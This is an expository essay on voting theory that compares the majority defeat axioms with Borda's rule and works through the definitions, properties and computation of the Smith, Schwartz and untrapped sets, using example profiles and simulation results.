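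The argument is part of the proof of Kenneth May's well-known 1952 theorem characterising majority rule for two candidates. The argument alone does not establish full majority rule, because a rule on which x defeats y only with two thirds of the votes also satisfies all three conditions. Under that rule, a candidate with 60% of the votes defeats nobody. May ruled out such thresholds by requiring that a single changed vote be enough to break a tie. Holliday and Pacuit think that requirement is much too strong for elections with more candidates, so they use two others. If every voter prefers x to y, x must defeat y, and adding two voters with opposite ballots must not cancel a defeat. If the only voter prefers x, then x defeats y. Adding pairs of opposite ballots gives votes of 2 to 1, 3 to 2, 4 to 3 and so on, and x must still defeat y each time.

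Extending the result to any number of candidates requires assuming that a defeat survives the deletion of other candidates, so that if x defeats y in the full election, x also defeats y when all the others are removed from the ballots. By the two-candidate result, x then beats y in the reduced election. Deleting the others does not change how anyone ranks x against y, so x also beats y in the full election, which is the relation form of the result.

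Coherent IIA, a broader axiom that weakens Arrow's independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA), implies that defeats survive when other candidates are removed. Under Arrow's condition, whether x defeats y depends only on how each voter ranks those two, so defeats must also survive when candidates are added. That causes a problem in Condorcet's cycle, where a should defeat b if only those two stand. When c stands too, a rule that treats voters and candidates equally and leaves someone undefeated cannot let a defeat b. Adding a candidate can create a cycle that gives a reason to suspend a verdict, whereas removing one can only take such reasons away.

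Plurality, instant runoff and the Borda rule all satisfy anonymity, neutrality and two-candidate monotonicity, so wherever they violate majority defeat, they must also violate the deletion condition. An opponent who defends one of these rules therefore has to object to that condition. In Profile 2, d defeats a under plurality, but if b and c leave, a defeats d. In Burlington, p defeats d under instant runoff, but if r leaves, d defeats p. Few people would defend these reversals in themselves. The Borda rule has a more serious defence, because its supporters think that deleting candidates discards information.

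### Adding candidates one at a time

The choice form also follows from a condition on winning sets alone, with no defeat relation. Under stability for winners, if x would win without y, and x beats y, then x still wins after y joins. Holliday and Pacuit also define a strong version, which requires only that y not beat x, so it also covers ties.

Ordinary stability ensures that a Condorcet winner remains a winner as the other candidates join one at a time. Strong stability ensures the same for any unbeaten candidate, since no newcomer beats them, so it implies the choice form. Ordinary stability is not enough for this proof, because in Profile 1 it does not guarantee that candidate a remains a winner when b or c joins.

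The deletion condition and the relation form together imply strong stability. Suppose a would be undefeated without b, and b does not beat a, but some candidate defeats a once b joins. By the relation form, that candidate is not b, so it must be another candidate c. By the deletion condition, c still defeats a if b is removed, which contradicts the assumption that a was undefeated without b.

Stability draws on expansion consistency, a principle from the theory of individual choice which says that an option chosen from each of two menus should also be chosen from the combined menu. Strong stability applies this with the existing field as one menu and a two-candidate contest with the newcomer as the other. Holliday and colleagues explain why the opposite principle, that a winner from a large field must win in any smaller one, is unacceptable for voting. In Condorcet's cycle, equal treatment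 makes all three candidates win. The principle would then require b to remain a winner against a alone, although a beats b.

Stability rules out a kind of spoiler effect. In Burlington, the Democrat d would win without r. When r joins, d no longer wins, even though a majority prefers d to r and r does not win either. The 2000 presidential election in Florida probably had the same structure. George W. Bush beat Al Gore by 537 votes, 2,912,790 to 2,912,253, while 97,488 people voted for Ralph Nader. Most voters likely preferred Gore to Nader, and Gore would likely have won if Nader had withdrawn. These preferences have to be inferred because plurality ballots record only one choice, whereas Burlington's ranked ballots recorded them directly.

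Stability allows a candidate to lose when a newcomer who beats them enters. Suppose a beats c by 1, b beats a by 3 and c beats b by 5. Without b, candidate a wins. With b present, Holliday and Pacuit think c should win, because c's only loss is the narrowest of the three. They accept that b's entry makes a lose, since most voters prefer b to a.

The choice form is weaker than strong stability because it applies only to unbeaten candidates. Minimax satisfies the choice form, since an unbeaten candidate has no losses, but it violates even ordinary stability. In Profile 2 it elects d alone, but without d it would elect a, b and c, all of whom beat d.

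Beat Path, a rule that Markus Schulze proposed, also violates stability. The strength of a majority path is its smallest margin, and x defeats y if the strongest path from x to y is stronger than the strongest path from y to x. Beat Path's winners are always among Split Cycle's, and there are often fewer of them. In Holliday and Pacuit's simulated elections with seven candidates and between 9 and 1,001 voters, Beat Path violated stability in more than half of the sampled profiles where it had fewer winners than Split Cycle. For Ranked Pairs, another rule that uses the sizes of majorities, the proportion was around 85% in the four combinations of candidate and voter numbers that they could test with random ballots.

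This trade-off extends beyond those two rules. Holliday and colleagues prove that no rule that treats voters and candidates equally in elections of every size can satisfy both stability for winners and the modest requirement that exactly one candidate win whenever no two margins are equal. The choice form of majority defeat is compatible with that requirement. Minimax satisfies the choice form, and it always elects a single candidate when the margins are all different, because the candidates' worst losses are then all different too. Someone who wants one winner as often as possible therefore has a reason to accept the choice form and reject stability.

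### The objection from strength of preference

A majority comparison records how many voters prefer x to y, but not how strongly they prefer x. In an example that Holliday and Pacuit use, one voter has the ballot xabcy and three have yxabc. The Borda rule gives a candidate one point for each candidate below them on each ballot, so x gets 13 points (4 + 3 × 3) and y gets 12 (0 + 3 × 4). Borda elects x, although three of the four voters put y first and y beats every rival by three votes to one.

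A defender of Borda can call the result a sensible compromise. If x wins instead of y, three voters get their second choice instead of their first, a loss of one place each, while the fourth gets their first choice instead of their last, a gain of four places. *Non-Borda elections under relaxed IIA conditions* (Gendler, 2024) describes the underlying idea that the candidates a voter places between x and y are some evidence of how strongly the voter prefers one to the other.

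Maskin (2024), in *Borda's Rule and Arrow's Independence Condition*, objects to IIA because a rule that satisfies it cannot respond to the intensity of voters' preferences. (Maskin had earlier argued, with Amartya Sen, for using Condorcet methods in American presidential primaries.) Maskin's replacement condition lets a rule's ranking of x and y depend on how each voter ranks them and on which candidates the voter ranks between them. Among rules that rank all the candidates, only Borda satisfies this condition together with several others that most familiar rules satisfy. The result depends partly on those other conditions, though. For three candidates, Gendler constructs rules that satisfy Maskin's condition and other sensible requirements but are far from Borda.

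A second defence, which does not depend on intensity, comes from Donald Saari, the best-known modern advocate of the Borda rule. He points out that a candidate's Borda score is the sum of the votes they receive in all their pairwise contests. Saari (2006), in *Which is better*, adds that in a cycle these totals cancel out and leave a tie. In the four-voter election, x loses to y by 2 but beats a, b and c by 4 each, so x's margins add up to 10. Candidate y beats all four rivals by 2, for a total of 8. On this view, pairwise majorities are good evidence, but it is a mistake to let the single contest between x and y outweigh the other six.

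### Replies to the objection

Positions on a ballot are a poor measure of intensity. The first voter might rate the candidates 100, 99, 98, 97 and 96, while each of the others rates y at 100 and everyone else below 10. The ballots would be the same, but x would be a much worse compromise than y. A defender can answer that the number of places between two candidates is still the best evidence available. If voters' ratings were random draws from a uniform scale, the expected gap between two candidates would be proportional to the number of places between them. But parties and candidates don't decide at random who stands, and voters don't decide at random what to write.

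The first voter may have put y last for tactical reasons. If that voter's honest ballot is xyabc, an honest vote would give y 15 points and x still 13, so y would win. The voter changes the result by moving y below a, b and c, who have no chance of winning.

The result also depends on how many of the candidates a, b and c stand, even though all four voters rank x above all three.

| Other candidates standing | Score of x | Score of y | Borda winners |
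|---|---|---|---|
| a, b, c | 13 | 12 | x |
| a, b | 9 | 9 | x and y |
| a | 5 | 6 | y |
| none | 1 | 3 | y |

Nobody's opinion of x or y changes from row to row. Supporters of x could secure the election by persuading enough similar but less popular candidates to stand. Maskin argues that the modified condition is still strong enough to rule out spoilers, but Holliday and Pacuit give a five-voter example against this. When two voters rank c above a and three rank a above c, Borda elects a. If b joins, and the two voters now rank the candidates c, b, a and the three rank them a, c, b, the scores are 7 for c, 6 for a and 2 for b. Candidate c now wins instead of a, even though b itself loses the election and a beats b head to head.

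Holliday and Pacuit also attack the modified condition directly, with a pair of four-candidate elections like this one. In the first election, three voters have the ballot abcd and one has bcda. In the second, the ballots are abcd, bcda, cdab and dabc. Each voter in the first election has a counterpart in the second who ranks a and b in the same order and with the same candidates between them. Maskin's condition therefore requires the same result between a and b in both elections. In the second election, the candidates are in symmetrical positions, so no candidate can defeat another. In the first, three of the four voters rank a first, which makes a the Condorcet winner, and Holliday and Pacuit would say that a should clearly defeat b.

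This argument is unlikely to persuade a committed supporter of Borda. In the first election a and b have 9 points each, so Borda also produces a tie there, and its supporter can deny that a should defeat b. The premise that a Condorcet winner in an election without cycles defeats everyone is close to what the two sides disagree about. The table above does not have this weakness, since a person can object to the influence of a, b and c without already having a view about Condorcet winners.

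Mathias Risse reaches a similar verdict on the wider dispute in *Why the count de Borda cannot beat the Marquis de Condorcet* (2005). He argues that Saari's objections to majority rule and positive case for Borda both fail, but he also thinks that neither side has arguments that should convince the other.

### What a loser's supporters can be told

Holliday and Pacuit's most distinctive argument is about justifying a result to the people who lost. They think that if x keeps y out of the winning set, y's supporters should be able to see that a majority prefers x to y. In the Borda example, y lost to x even though three of the four voters put y first. One can tell those three that x had 13 points to y's 12, which is true and easy to check. But this explanation depends on their own low ranking of a, b and c, which gave x most of its points.

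Holliday and Pacuit also make this argument against Condorcet-consistent rules. In a four-candidate version of their example, a beats b, b beats c, c beats d and d beats b, each by 4, while d beats a by 2 and a ties with c. Beat Path elects a alone, because a has a majority path of strength 4 to every rival and no path back to a is stronger than 2. This result satisfies the choice form, since each of b, c and d loses to another candidate by majority. But under Beat Path only a defeats d, and most voters prefer d to a. Although c beats d, Beat Path does not count this as a defeat, because b, c and d form a cycle with equal margins. Holliday and Pacuit find it hard to see what one could say to d's supporters.

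The argument therefore supports the relation form, which Beat Path violates here, as well as the choice form. But satisfying the relation form can leave several winners. Split Cycle, which accepts only direct defeats, elects a, c and d in this election, and a tiebreak must then choose among them. A supporter of Beat Path could reasonably reply that a lottery is no easier to justify to the two candidates who lose it.

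Ties should count in a candidate's favour for the same reason. In Profile 1, no majority prefers a to b or b to a. If each had to beat the other to be in the winning set, neither would qualify. Holliday and Pacuit instead require a reason to exclude a candidate, and they do not treat an even split as sufficient.

When there is a cycle, however, the choice form of majority defeat guarantees the losers very little. Suppose minimax elects d in Profile 2. Each loser's supporters can be told that another candidate beats theirs: c beats a, a beats b, and b beats c. But those candidates also lost, and all three beat d.

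## The Smith set and the Schwartz set

In Profile 2, a, b and c beat one another in a cycle, so none of them is a Condorcet winner. But each of them beats d, just as a Condorcet winner beats every rival. The Smith set extends the idea of a Condorcet winner to such groups. It is the smallest group in which every member beats every candidate outside the group. The Schwartz set similarly extends the idea of an unbeaten candidate, starting from groups whose members never lose to an outsider.

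### Definitions by domination

A nonempty set of candidates is dominant if each member beats each candidate outside the set. The set of all candidates is always dominant, since there is nobody outside it to beat. A single candidate forms a dominant set exactly when that candidate is the Condorcet winner. The Smith set is the smallest dominant set.

This definition works only if no profile has two different smallest dominant sets. Suppose X and Y are both dominant and neither contains the other. Then some candidate x is in X but not in Y, and some candidate y is in Y but not in X. Because X is dominant, x beats y, and because Y is dominant, y beats x, which is a contradiction. So of any two dominant sets, one contains the other. Brandt and Lederer describe this as a hierarchy of dominant sets for each profile, and with finitely many candidates the hierarchy has a smallest member. In Profile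 2, the hierarchy consists of {a, b, c} and {a, b, c, d}.

A nonempty set of candidates is undominated if no candidate outside it beats any member, though members may tie with outsiders. A single candidate forms an undominated set exactly when no other candidate beats that candidate.

Undominated sets are not always nested. In Profile 1, where b beats c and a ties with both, the undominated sets are {a}, {b}, {a, b}, {b, c} and {a, b, c}. Neither {a} nor {b} contains the other, so there is no single smallest undominated set. The Schwartz set is therefore defined as the union of all minimal undominated sets, which are those that contain no smaller undominated set. In Profile 1 the minimal sets are {a} and {b}, so the Schwartz set is {a, b}. The Schwartz set is never empty, because the set of all candidates is undominated and is either minimal itself or contains a minimal undominated set.

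Two different minimal undominated sets never overlap. If they did, anyone who beat a candidate in the overlap would have to belong to both sets. The overlap would then be a smaller undominated set, which is impossible because the sets are minimal. A member of one minimal set also cannot beat a member of another, so the two candidates tie. A profile without pairwise ties therefore has only one minimal undominated set.

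### Definitions by paths

A weak path is like a majority path, except that each candidate may either beat or tie the next. The Smith set consists of the candidates who have a weak path to every other candidate.

No candidate outside the Smith set qualifies, because none has a weak path to a member. Such a path would have to enter the set at some step, where an outsider would beat or tie with a member. This is impossible because every member beats every outsider.

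Every member of the Smith set qualifies. Let x be a member, and consider the group made up of x and everyone x can reach by weak paths. If anyone were left out, they would beat everyone in the group, since otherwise x could reach them too. Those left out would then form a dominant set without x. But the Smith set lies inside every dominant set, so x would not be a member.

A candidate x belongs to the Schwartz set if and only if x has a majority path to every candidate who has a majority path to x. Every unbeaten candidate belongs to the set, because no majority path leads to them.

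The proof uses the set A(x), which contains x and every candidate with a majority path to x. Any candidate who beats a member of A(x) also has a majority path to x and so belongs to A(x), which means A(x) is undominated. It is the smallest undominated set containing x, because any such set must include everyone who beats x, everyone who beats them, and so on. So x is in the Schwartz set exactly when A(x) is a minimal undominated set.

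Suppose x has a majority path to every candidate that has one to x. Any undominated set inside A(x) that contains a candidate y must also contain every candidate with a majority path to y. These include x, so the set must contain all of A(x), and A(x) is minimal. Suppose instead that some y has a majority path to x, but x has none to y. Then A(y) is an undominated set inside A(x) that leaves out x, so A(x) is not minimal.

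In a footnote, Brandt and Lederer describe the Schwartz set more simply, as the candidates who have a majority path to every other candidate. This description works only when there are no ties. In Profile 1, the only majority path runs from b to c, so no candidate has a path to every other and the description gives the empty set. The problem goes away if a candidate only needs a majority path back to each candidate who has a majority path to them.

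### Origins and names

The economist Benjamin Ward described both sets in 1961, in an analysis of groups that make a series of majority decisions. In that setting, a path represents a sequence of votes. If a beats b and b beats c, a group that starts with c can move to b by one majority vote and then to a by another.

Later authors rediscovered the Smith set several times. I. J. Good described it in 1971. In 1973, John H. Smith proposed that every member of a dominant set should rank above every outsider, but he did not single out the smallest such set. Peter Fishburn singled out that smallest set in 1977 and named the resulting requirement after Smith. Brandt and Lederer list "Good set", "weak closure maximality" (from Amartya Sen) and "top cycle" among the Smith set's other names.

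Thomas Schwartz introduced the Schwartz set in 1970 as a possible standard of rational choice when preferences form cycles. Rajat Deb proved its path characterisation in 1977. In a 1986 book, Schwartz called the Smith set GETCHA, for "generalized top-choice assumption", and the Schwartz set GOCHA, for "generalized optimal choice axiom". "Top cycle" is the least reliable name, because some authors use it for the Smith set and others for the Schwartz set.

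### One set inside the other

The Schwartz set is a subset of the Smith set. If x is outside the Smith set, every member s of the Smith set beats x, and x has no weak path back to s. Every majority path is also a weak path, so x has no majority path back to s either. A member of the Schwartz set must have a majority path back to every candidate that beats it, so x is not in the Schwartz set.

If there are no pairwise ties, every weak path is a majority path. Each member of the Smith set then has a majority path to every other candidate, including any with a majority path to it, so the Smith and Schwartz sets are equal. This is always the case when an odd number of voters submit strict, complete rankings, because pairwise ties are then impossible.

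The Smith set and the Schwartz set are equal if no two members of the Smith set tie with each other. A weak path that leaves the Smith set cannot return to it, so ties among outsiders make no difference. The sets can also be equal when members tie. For example, if a beats b, b beats c, c beats d and d beats a, while a ties with c and b ties with d, both sets contain all four candidates.

### Finding both sets

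A strongly connected component of a graph is a group of points in which one can travel from any point to any other along the arrows, and which cannot be enlarged without losing this property. A point that shares no cycle with another is a component by itself. The Smith set and the Schwartz set come from the components of two different graphs.

The Smith set can be found by drawing an arrow from the winner of each pairwise contest to the loser, and arrows in both directions between candidates who tie. Every pair of candidates then has at least one arrow. All the arrows between two strongly connected components point the same way, since otherwise the two would merge. The components therefore form a single ranking, and the top one is the Smith set. The dominant sets are the top component, the top two together, the top three together, and so on.

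The Schwartz set can be found from the majority graph, which has no arrows for ties. Some components may therefore have no arrows between them, and several may have no arrow coming in from outside. The components with no arrow coming in from outside are the minimal undominated sets, and their union is the Schwartz set.

| | Components with two-way arrows for ties | Smith set | Components of the majority graph | Schwartz set |
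|---|---|---|---|---|
| Profile 1 | {a, b, c} | {a, b, c} | {a}, {b}, {c} | {a, b} |
| Profile 2 | {a, b, c}, {d} | {a, b, c} | {a, b, c}, {d} | {a, b, c} |
| Profile 3 | {a, b, c, d} | {a, b, c, d} | {a}, {b, c, d} | {a} |

In Profile 1, c is in the Smith set because it ties with a, and a ties with b. Without the arrows for ties, the only arrow left is the one for b's victory over c, so no arrow points to a or b.

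Profile 2 has no ties, so the two graphs are identical. The cycle joins a, b and c into one component, and d has no arrow back to any of them.

In Profile 3, a beats b and ties with c and d, while b, c and d form a cycle. All four candidates are in the Smith set, because c and d reach a through their ties with it, and b reaches a through c. In the majority graph, no arrow leads to a, but one leads from a to b, which is in the cycle. The Schwartz set is therefore {a}, although a beats only one of the other three candidates.

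Standard algorithms find the components in a number of steps roughly proportional to the number of pairs of candidates. In a small election, one can find the Smith set by hand from the candidates' Copeland scores (wins minus losses), because every member has a higher score than every outsider. Suppose the Smith set contains k of the m candidates. Each member beats all m − k outsiders and loses to at most k − 1 other members, so its score is at least m − 2k + 1. Each outsider loses to all k members and beats at most m − k − 1 other outsiders, so its score is at most m − 2k − 1.

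One can therefore start with any candidate who has the highest score, add everyone who beats or ties with that candidate, and repeat this for each candidate added until nobody is left to add. In Profile 3, the scores are 1 for a, 0 for c and d, and −1 for b. Starting from a, one adds c and d, who tie with a, and then b, who beats c.

Once the Smith set is known, one can ignore everyone outside it when finding the Schwartz set. No majority path leads from an outsider to a member, so outsiders do not affect which members have a majority path back to every candidate who has one to them.

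### A tempting shortcut

We can test whether a candidate is in the Smith set by looking only at their direct losses, without checking every majority path. A candidate x is in the Smith set exactly when x has a weak path, which may include ties, back to each candidate who beats x. This works because members have weak paths to everyone, while each outsider loses directly to a member to whom they have no weak path.

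The corresponding test for the Schwartz set would include every candidate who has a majority path back to each candidate who beats them directly. Some popular accounts define the Schwartz set this way, but this definition is wrong when there are ties.

In Profile 3, a passes because nobody beats it. Only b beats c, and c has the majority path c → d → b back to b, so c passes. Only c beats d, and d has the path d → b → c back to c, so d also passes. Candidate b fails because a beats b and no majority path leads to a. The test therefore gives {a, c, d}, while the Schwartz set is {a} and the Smith set is {a, b, c, d}. The test checks only direct defeats, and a and c tie, so it misses the majority path a → b → c, even though c has no path back to a.

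The shortcut always gives a set that contains the Schwartz set and lies within the Smith set. A candidate in the Schwartz set has a majority path back to every candidate with a majority path to them. A direct loss is a path of one step, so they also have a path back to everyone who beats them directly, and the shortcut includes them. A candidate outside the Smith set loses directly to a member and has no path back, so the shortcut excludes them. Without ties, all three sets are equal.

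This third set is usually called the untrapped set. Duggan (2007), in *A systematic approach to the construction of non-empty choice sets*, constructs it by deleting majority victories until no cycle remains. Each deletion must be necessary, meaning that restoring the deleted victory would bring back a cycle. The set consists of every candidate who is unbeaten after at least one such series of deletions. In Profile 3, deleting one victory from the cycle is enough.

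| Deleted victory | Unbeaten candidates |
|---|---|
| b over c | a, c |
| c over d | a, d |
| d over b | a |

Deleting d's victory does not help b, who still loses to a.

The untrapped set is also the set of candidates that Split Cycle could elect, given who beats whom but not by how much. Split Cycle discards the narrowest victories in each majority cycle and treats the remaining victories as defeats. If all margins are equal, it discards every victory that belongs to a cycle, so a candidate is undefeated exactly when they have a path back to everyone who beats them. With other margins, it may discard fewer victories, but it never discards a victory outside a cycle. Holliday and Pacuit state this path condition as part of a more general result about when a candidate can win under Split Cycle. All the margins in Profile 3 are 2, so Split Cycle elects a, c and d.

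### How a single tie changes the sets

A tie can enlarge the Smith set by adding weak paths, and it can shrink the Schwartz set by removing a majority path. In small electorates, one new voter is enough to produce either effect.

Suppose two voters have the ballot abc and one has cba. Candidate a beats both rivals by two votes to one, so the Smith set and the Schwartz set are both {a}. A fourth voter then joins with the ballot cab. Now a beats b by three votes to one, but c ties with both a and b. These ties link b to a, so the Smith set grows to {a, b, c}. Candidate b enters the set because of a voter who ranks b last. This violates negative involvement, which requires that a losing candidate not become a winner because a voter who ranks them last joins. The Schwartz set also grows, but only to {a, c}.

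Holliday and Pacuit give an example in which a new tie shrinks the Schwartz set. Candidate y beats x by 5, x beats z by 3, and z beats y by 1, so the Smith and Schwartz sets both contain all three candidates. Adding a voter with the ballot xyz reduces y's lead over x to 4, increases x's lead over z to 4, and makes y and z tie. Candidate x no longer has a chain of victories to y through z, so a ballot that ranks x first has removed x from the Schwartz set, which is now {y}. The Smith set still contains all three, because z's tie with y completes the weak path from x to y.

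The Smith set does not change when a candidate outside it withdraws, because the weak paths that connect its members do not pass through outsiders. The Schwartz set can change in this situation. In Profile 3, b is outside the Schwartz set, but if b withdraws, a's majority path to c disappears and c becomes unbeaten, so the set grows from {a} to {a, c}. Brandt and Lederer leave the Schwartz set out of their study because it violates fairly mild consistency and strategyproofness conditions.

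### How large the sets become

Without ties, the Smith set can never have exactly two members. One of the two would beat the other and every candidate outside the set, so it would form a smaller dominant set by itself. *Range results for some social choice correspondences* (2017) notes that with an odd number of voters, any single candidate can be the whole Smith set, but no pair can.

With an even number of voters, any nonempty set S can be the Smith set. In the same paper's construction, two voters rank the members of S at the top of their ballots in opposite orders and rank everyone else below in the same order. The remaining voters come in pairs with opposite ballots, which cancel out. All members of S then tie with one another and beat all the outsiders.

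Holliday and Pacuit estimated the average sizes of the sets in the limit of infinitely many voters, sampling 50,000 profiles for each number of candidates. In that limit the proportion of profiles with pairwise ties goes to zero, so the figures for the Smith set also apply to the Schwartz set. They include the uncovered set for comparison. When there are no ties, it consists of the candidates who reach every rival by a majority path of at most two steps.

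| Average number of winners | 3 candidates | 5 | 10 | 20 | 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Split Cycle | 1 | 1.03 | 1.16 | 1.42 | 1.62 |
| Copeland | 1.17 | 1.29 | 1.31 | 1.28 | 1.25 |
| Uncovered set | 1.17 | 1.53 | 2.46 | 4.56 | 6.82 |
| Smith set | 1.17 | 1.80 | 4.68 | 13.55 | 22.94 |

With three candidates, the Smith set contains either one candidate or all three. An average size of 1.17 therefore means that about 8.5% of the sampled profiles had a majority cycle. Split Cycle still elects one candidate in those profiles, because it uses the sizes of the majorities.

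With thirty candidates, the Smith set contains more than three quarters of the field on average, mainly because a path can be of any length. A candidate with many losses can still be in the set by beating one candidate who beats another, and so on up to the strongest candidates. The uncovered set, which limits paths to two steps, averages 6.82 candidates. Ignoring the sizes of majorities does not explain why the Smith set is so large, since Copeland's rule ignores them too and averages only 1.25 winners.

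The average also combines elections where the Smith set has one member with elections where it usually includes nearly all the candidates. In a separate simulation of 10,000 profiles with ten candidates and 5,001 voters, the Smith set had more than one member about half the time. If half the profiles have a one-member Smith set and the overall average is 4.68, the average in the other half must be about 8.4.

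Nicolaus Tideman called the rule that elects the whole Schwartz set "only half a voting rule" because it leaves cycles unresolved. These figures support that description if elections resemble the simulations. But the simulations draw each voter's ranking independently, with every ranking equally likely, which Holliday and Pacuit describe as a worst case for multiple winners. Almost all of the larger real elections counted earlier had a Condorcet winner, and both sets then contain only that candidate. The size of the sets matters more to a small committee with many options, which may face both ties and cycles.

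The theoretical results concern what happens as the number of candidates grows without limit. John Moon and Leo Moser showed in 1962 that the proportion of tournaments whose Smith set contains every candidate approaches 1. The result is easy to understand if a fair coin decides each pairwise contest. For a particular group of k of the m candidates to be dominant, all k(m − k) contests between the group and the rest must go its way, which has probability 2^(−k(m−k)). There are C(m, k) groups of size k, where C(m, k) is the number of ways to choose k candidates from m. The expected number of dominant groups that leave someone out is therefore

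C(m, 1)·2^(−(m−1)) + C(m, 2)·2^(−2(m−2)) + … + C(m, m−1)·2^(−(m−1)).

For ten candidates this sum is about 0.04, so the Smith set contains every candidate in at least 96% of such tournaments. The sum approaches zero as m grows. Mark Fey (2008) extended the result to the uncovered set, which also includes every candidate in almost all large tournaments.

Coin flips exaggerate how quickly the Smith set comes to contain every candidate in elections. With ten candidates, a Condorcet winner appears in about 2% of coin-flip tournaments (10 × 2^(−9)), but in about half of the simulated elections. Pairwise contests in an election are not independent, because a candidate whom many voters rank near the top tends to beat many rivals at once. Colin Bell nevertheless proved in 1981 that, for random ballots too, the proportion of profiles whose Smith set contains everyone approaches 1 if the number of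 voters goes to infinity first and then the number of candidates does.

### Candidates whom every voter ranks below another

The Pareto principle requires that a candidate y not win if every voter ranks some other candidate x above y. The Smith set violates this principle in Profile 1. Both voters rank b above c, but c is in the Smith set because c ties with a and a ties with b. The Schwartz set excludes c in this profile.

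The Schwartz set also violates the principle, for example when three voters cast the ballots abcd, bcda and cdab. Candidate a beats b, b beats c and d beats a, each by two votes to one, and c beats d by three votes to none. These victories form a cycle through all four candidates, so both sets contain all of them, including d, even though every voter ranks d below c.

A series of majority votes could even lead the group from c to d, although all three voters prefer c. Two of the three would replace c with b, two would replace b with a, and two would replace a with d.

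The Schwartz set can contain a candidate whom every voter ranks below some other candidate only if there are at least four candidates. Suppose everyone ranks x above y, so that x beats y. To be in the Schwartz set, y needs a majority path back to x. But if y beats z, then x also beats z, because every voter who ranks y above z also ranks x above z. The path therefore needs at least two candidates between y and x.

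In Holliday and Pacuit's comparison of voting rules, the Smith set and the Schwartz set are the only rules that violate the Pareto principle. Brandt and Lederer consider this the main disadvantage of the Smith set but think it is tolerable. They argue that unanimous preferences become rarer as the number of voters grows, and that most real elections have a Condorcet winner, to whom no other candidate can be unanimously preferred. This argument is weaker for a committee of three, where all the voters often agree on how to rank two candidates.

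They also mention a modified rule that first removes every candidate whom all voters rank below the same other candidate, then takes the Smith set of the rest. With the three ballots above, it removes d and elects a, b and c. The modified rule satisfies the Pareto principle, but it is no longer margin-based, because adding a ballot and its exact reverse leaves every margin unchanged but ends any unanimity. If two such ballots are added to the three above, the Smith set still contains all four candidates, but the modified rule no longer removes d and so elects all four.

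## What the two sets imply for the two axioms

A rule can use the Smith set or the Schwartz set as a shortlist and choose among its members by margins, scores or some other method, instead of electing the whole set. The Smith criterion requires every winner to be in the Smith set, and the Schwartz criterion requires every winner to be in the Schwartz set. Like Condorcet consistency, both criteria limit who may win, so neither guarantees majority defeat, which limits who may lose.

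### From the Schwartz criterion to Condorcet consistency

The Schwartz criterion implies the Smith criterion because the Schwartz set lies inside the Smith set. The Smith criterion in turn implies Condorcet consistency. If x is the Condorcet winner, the Smith set is {x}, so x wins alone.

Neither implication can be reversed. The rule that elects the whole Smith set satisfies the Smith criterion, but in Profile 1 it elects c, who is outside the Schwartz set {a, b}. Minimax is Condorcet consistent, but in Profile 2 it elects d, who is outside the Smith set {a, b, c}.

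With an odd number of strict ballots, the two sets are equal, so the two criteria are equivalent. In such elections, the Smith criterion is still stronger than Condorcet consistency when there are more than three candidates, as Profile 2 shows with nine voters. With three candidates and no ties, there is either a Condorcet winner or a cycle that includes all three. The Smith set excludes nobody in such a cycle, so the Smith criterion requires nothing beyond Condorcet consistency.

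The Smith criterion allows candidates outside the Smith set to influence which of its members win. Suppose a rule elects the members of the Smith set with the most first places. In Profile 2, a has three first places, b has two and c has none, so a wins. If d withdraws, the four voters who ranked d first have b or c at the top, and a, b and c all win with three first places each.

Holliday and Pacuit discuss a stronger condition that prevents this, independence of Smith-dominated alternatives, which requires that deleting a candidate outside the Smith set never change the winners. It implies the Smith criterion, because deleting a winner from outside the set would change the winners. Stability for winners guarantees half of the condition, namely that anyone who would win if only the members of the Smith set stood still wins when the outsiders join, since each member beats each outsider. Split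 Cycle satisfies the whole condition.

### What the winning set must include

A rule satisfies both axioms if its winners always include the whole Schwartz set and always lie inside the Smith set. Every unbeaten candidate belongs to the Schwartz set and therefore wins, which is the choice form of majority defeat. Condorcet consistency follows from the Smith criterion. The rules that elect exactly the Smith set, the Schwartz set or the untrapped set all meet this condition.

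A rule can also satisfy both axioms without electing the whole Schwartz set. If a beats b by 1, b beats c by 3 and c beats a by 5, the Schwartz set contains all three candidates, but Split Cycle elects only b.

A rule can elect only members of the Schwartz set and still violate majority defeat. One such rule elects the members of the Schwartz set with the most wins minus losses against all other candidates. It satisfies the Schwartz criterion, so it is Condorcet consistent. In Profile 1, b has one win and one tie, while a has two ties, so the rule elects b alone even though no candidate beats a. This can happen only when there are ties, because without them Condorcet consistency already implies the choice form.

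### Defeats that form no cycle

In Profile 2, the winning set {d} satisfies the choice form, but a, b and c each lose only to one of the other two. Any majority-backed explanation of their losses must therefore use all three victories in the cycle. It cannot use d, because d beats nobody.

One can require a better explanation, namely a defeat relation without cycles in which a majority backs every defeat and the undefeated candidates are exactly the winners. A short derivation shows that a winning set meets this standard exactly when it contains at least one member of every minimal undominated set. The union of the minimal undominated sets is the Schwartz set.

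To prove that the condition is necessary, suppose such a defeat relation exists, and let S be a minimal undominated set. We start with any member of S. If nobody defeats this candidate, S contains a winner. Otherwise, whoever defeats the candidate also beats them and so must belong to S, and we repeat the step with the defeater. Since there are finitely many candidates and no cycles of defeats, the search must end at an undefeated member of S. Holliday and Pacuit use the same kind of argument to show that under Split Cycle, a chain of defeats leads from some winner to each loser.

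To prove that the condition is sufficient, suppose the winning set W contains a member of every minimal undominated set, and let y be a loser. The set A(y), which contains y and everyone with a majority path to y, is undominated. It therefore contains a minimal undominated set and hence a winner, who has a majority path to y.

Let the distance of y be the number of steps in the shortest majority path from any winner to y, so every winner has distance 0. Let x defeat y exactly when x beats y and the distance of x is one less than the distance of y. Every loser has a defeater, the candidate just before them on a shortest path. Nobody defeats a winner, because no distance is less than 0. Distances increase along every chain of defeats, so no chain returns to its start.

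Without pairwise ties, the Smith set is the only minimal undominated set. An acyclic explanation then exists exactly when at least one winner belongs to the Smith set. In Profile 2, the choice form allows all 15 nonempty winning sets, and the stricter standard excludes only {d}. For example, b can win alone under a relation in which b defeats c and d, c defeats a, and a's victory over b does not count as a defeat.

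The standard can let weak candidates win. In Profile 2 it allows {a, d}, because a can defeat b, b can defeat c, and no defeat has to involve d. Candidate d then wins despite losing to every other candidate. Like the choice form, this standard only specifies who must be included, so it does not imply Condorcet consistency.

The choice form requires every unbeaten candidate to win. These are the candidates who form a minimal undominated set on their own. The stricter standard also requires at least one winner from each larger minimal undominated set. Each larger set contains a cycle, because there is a majority path from every member to every other.

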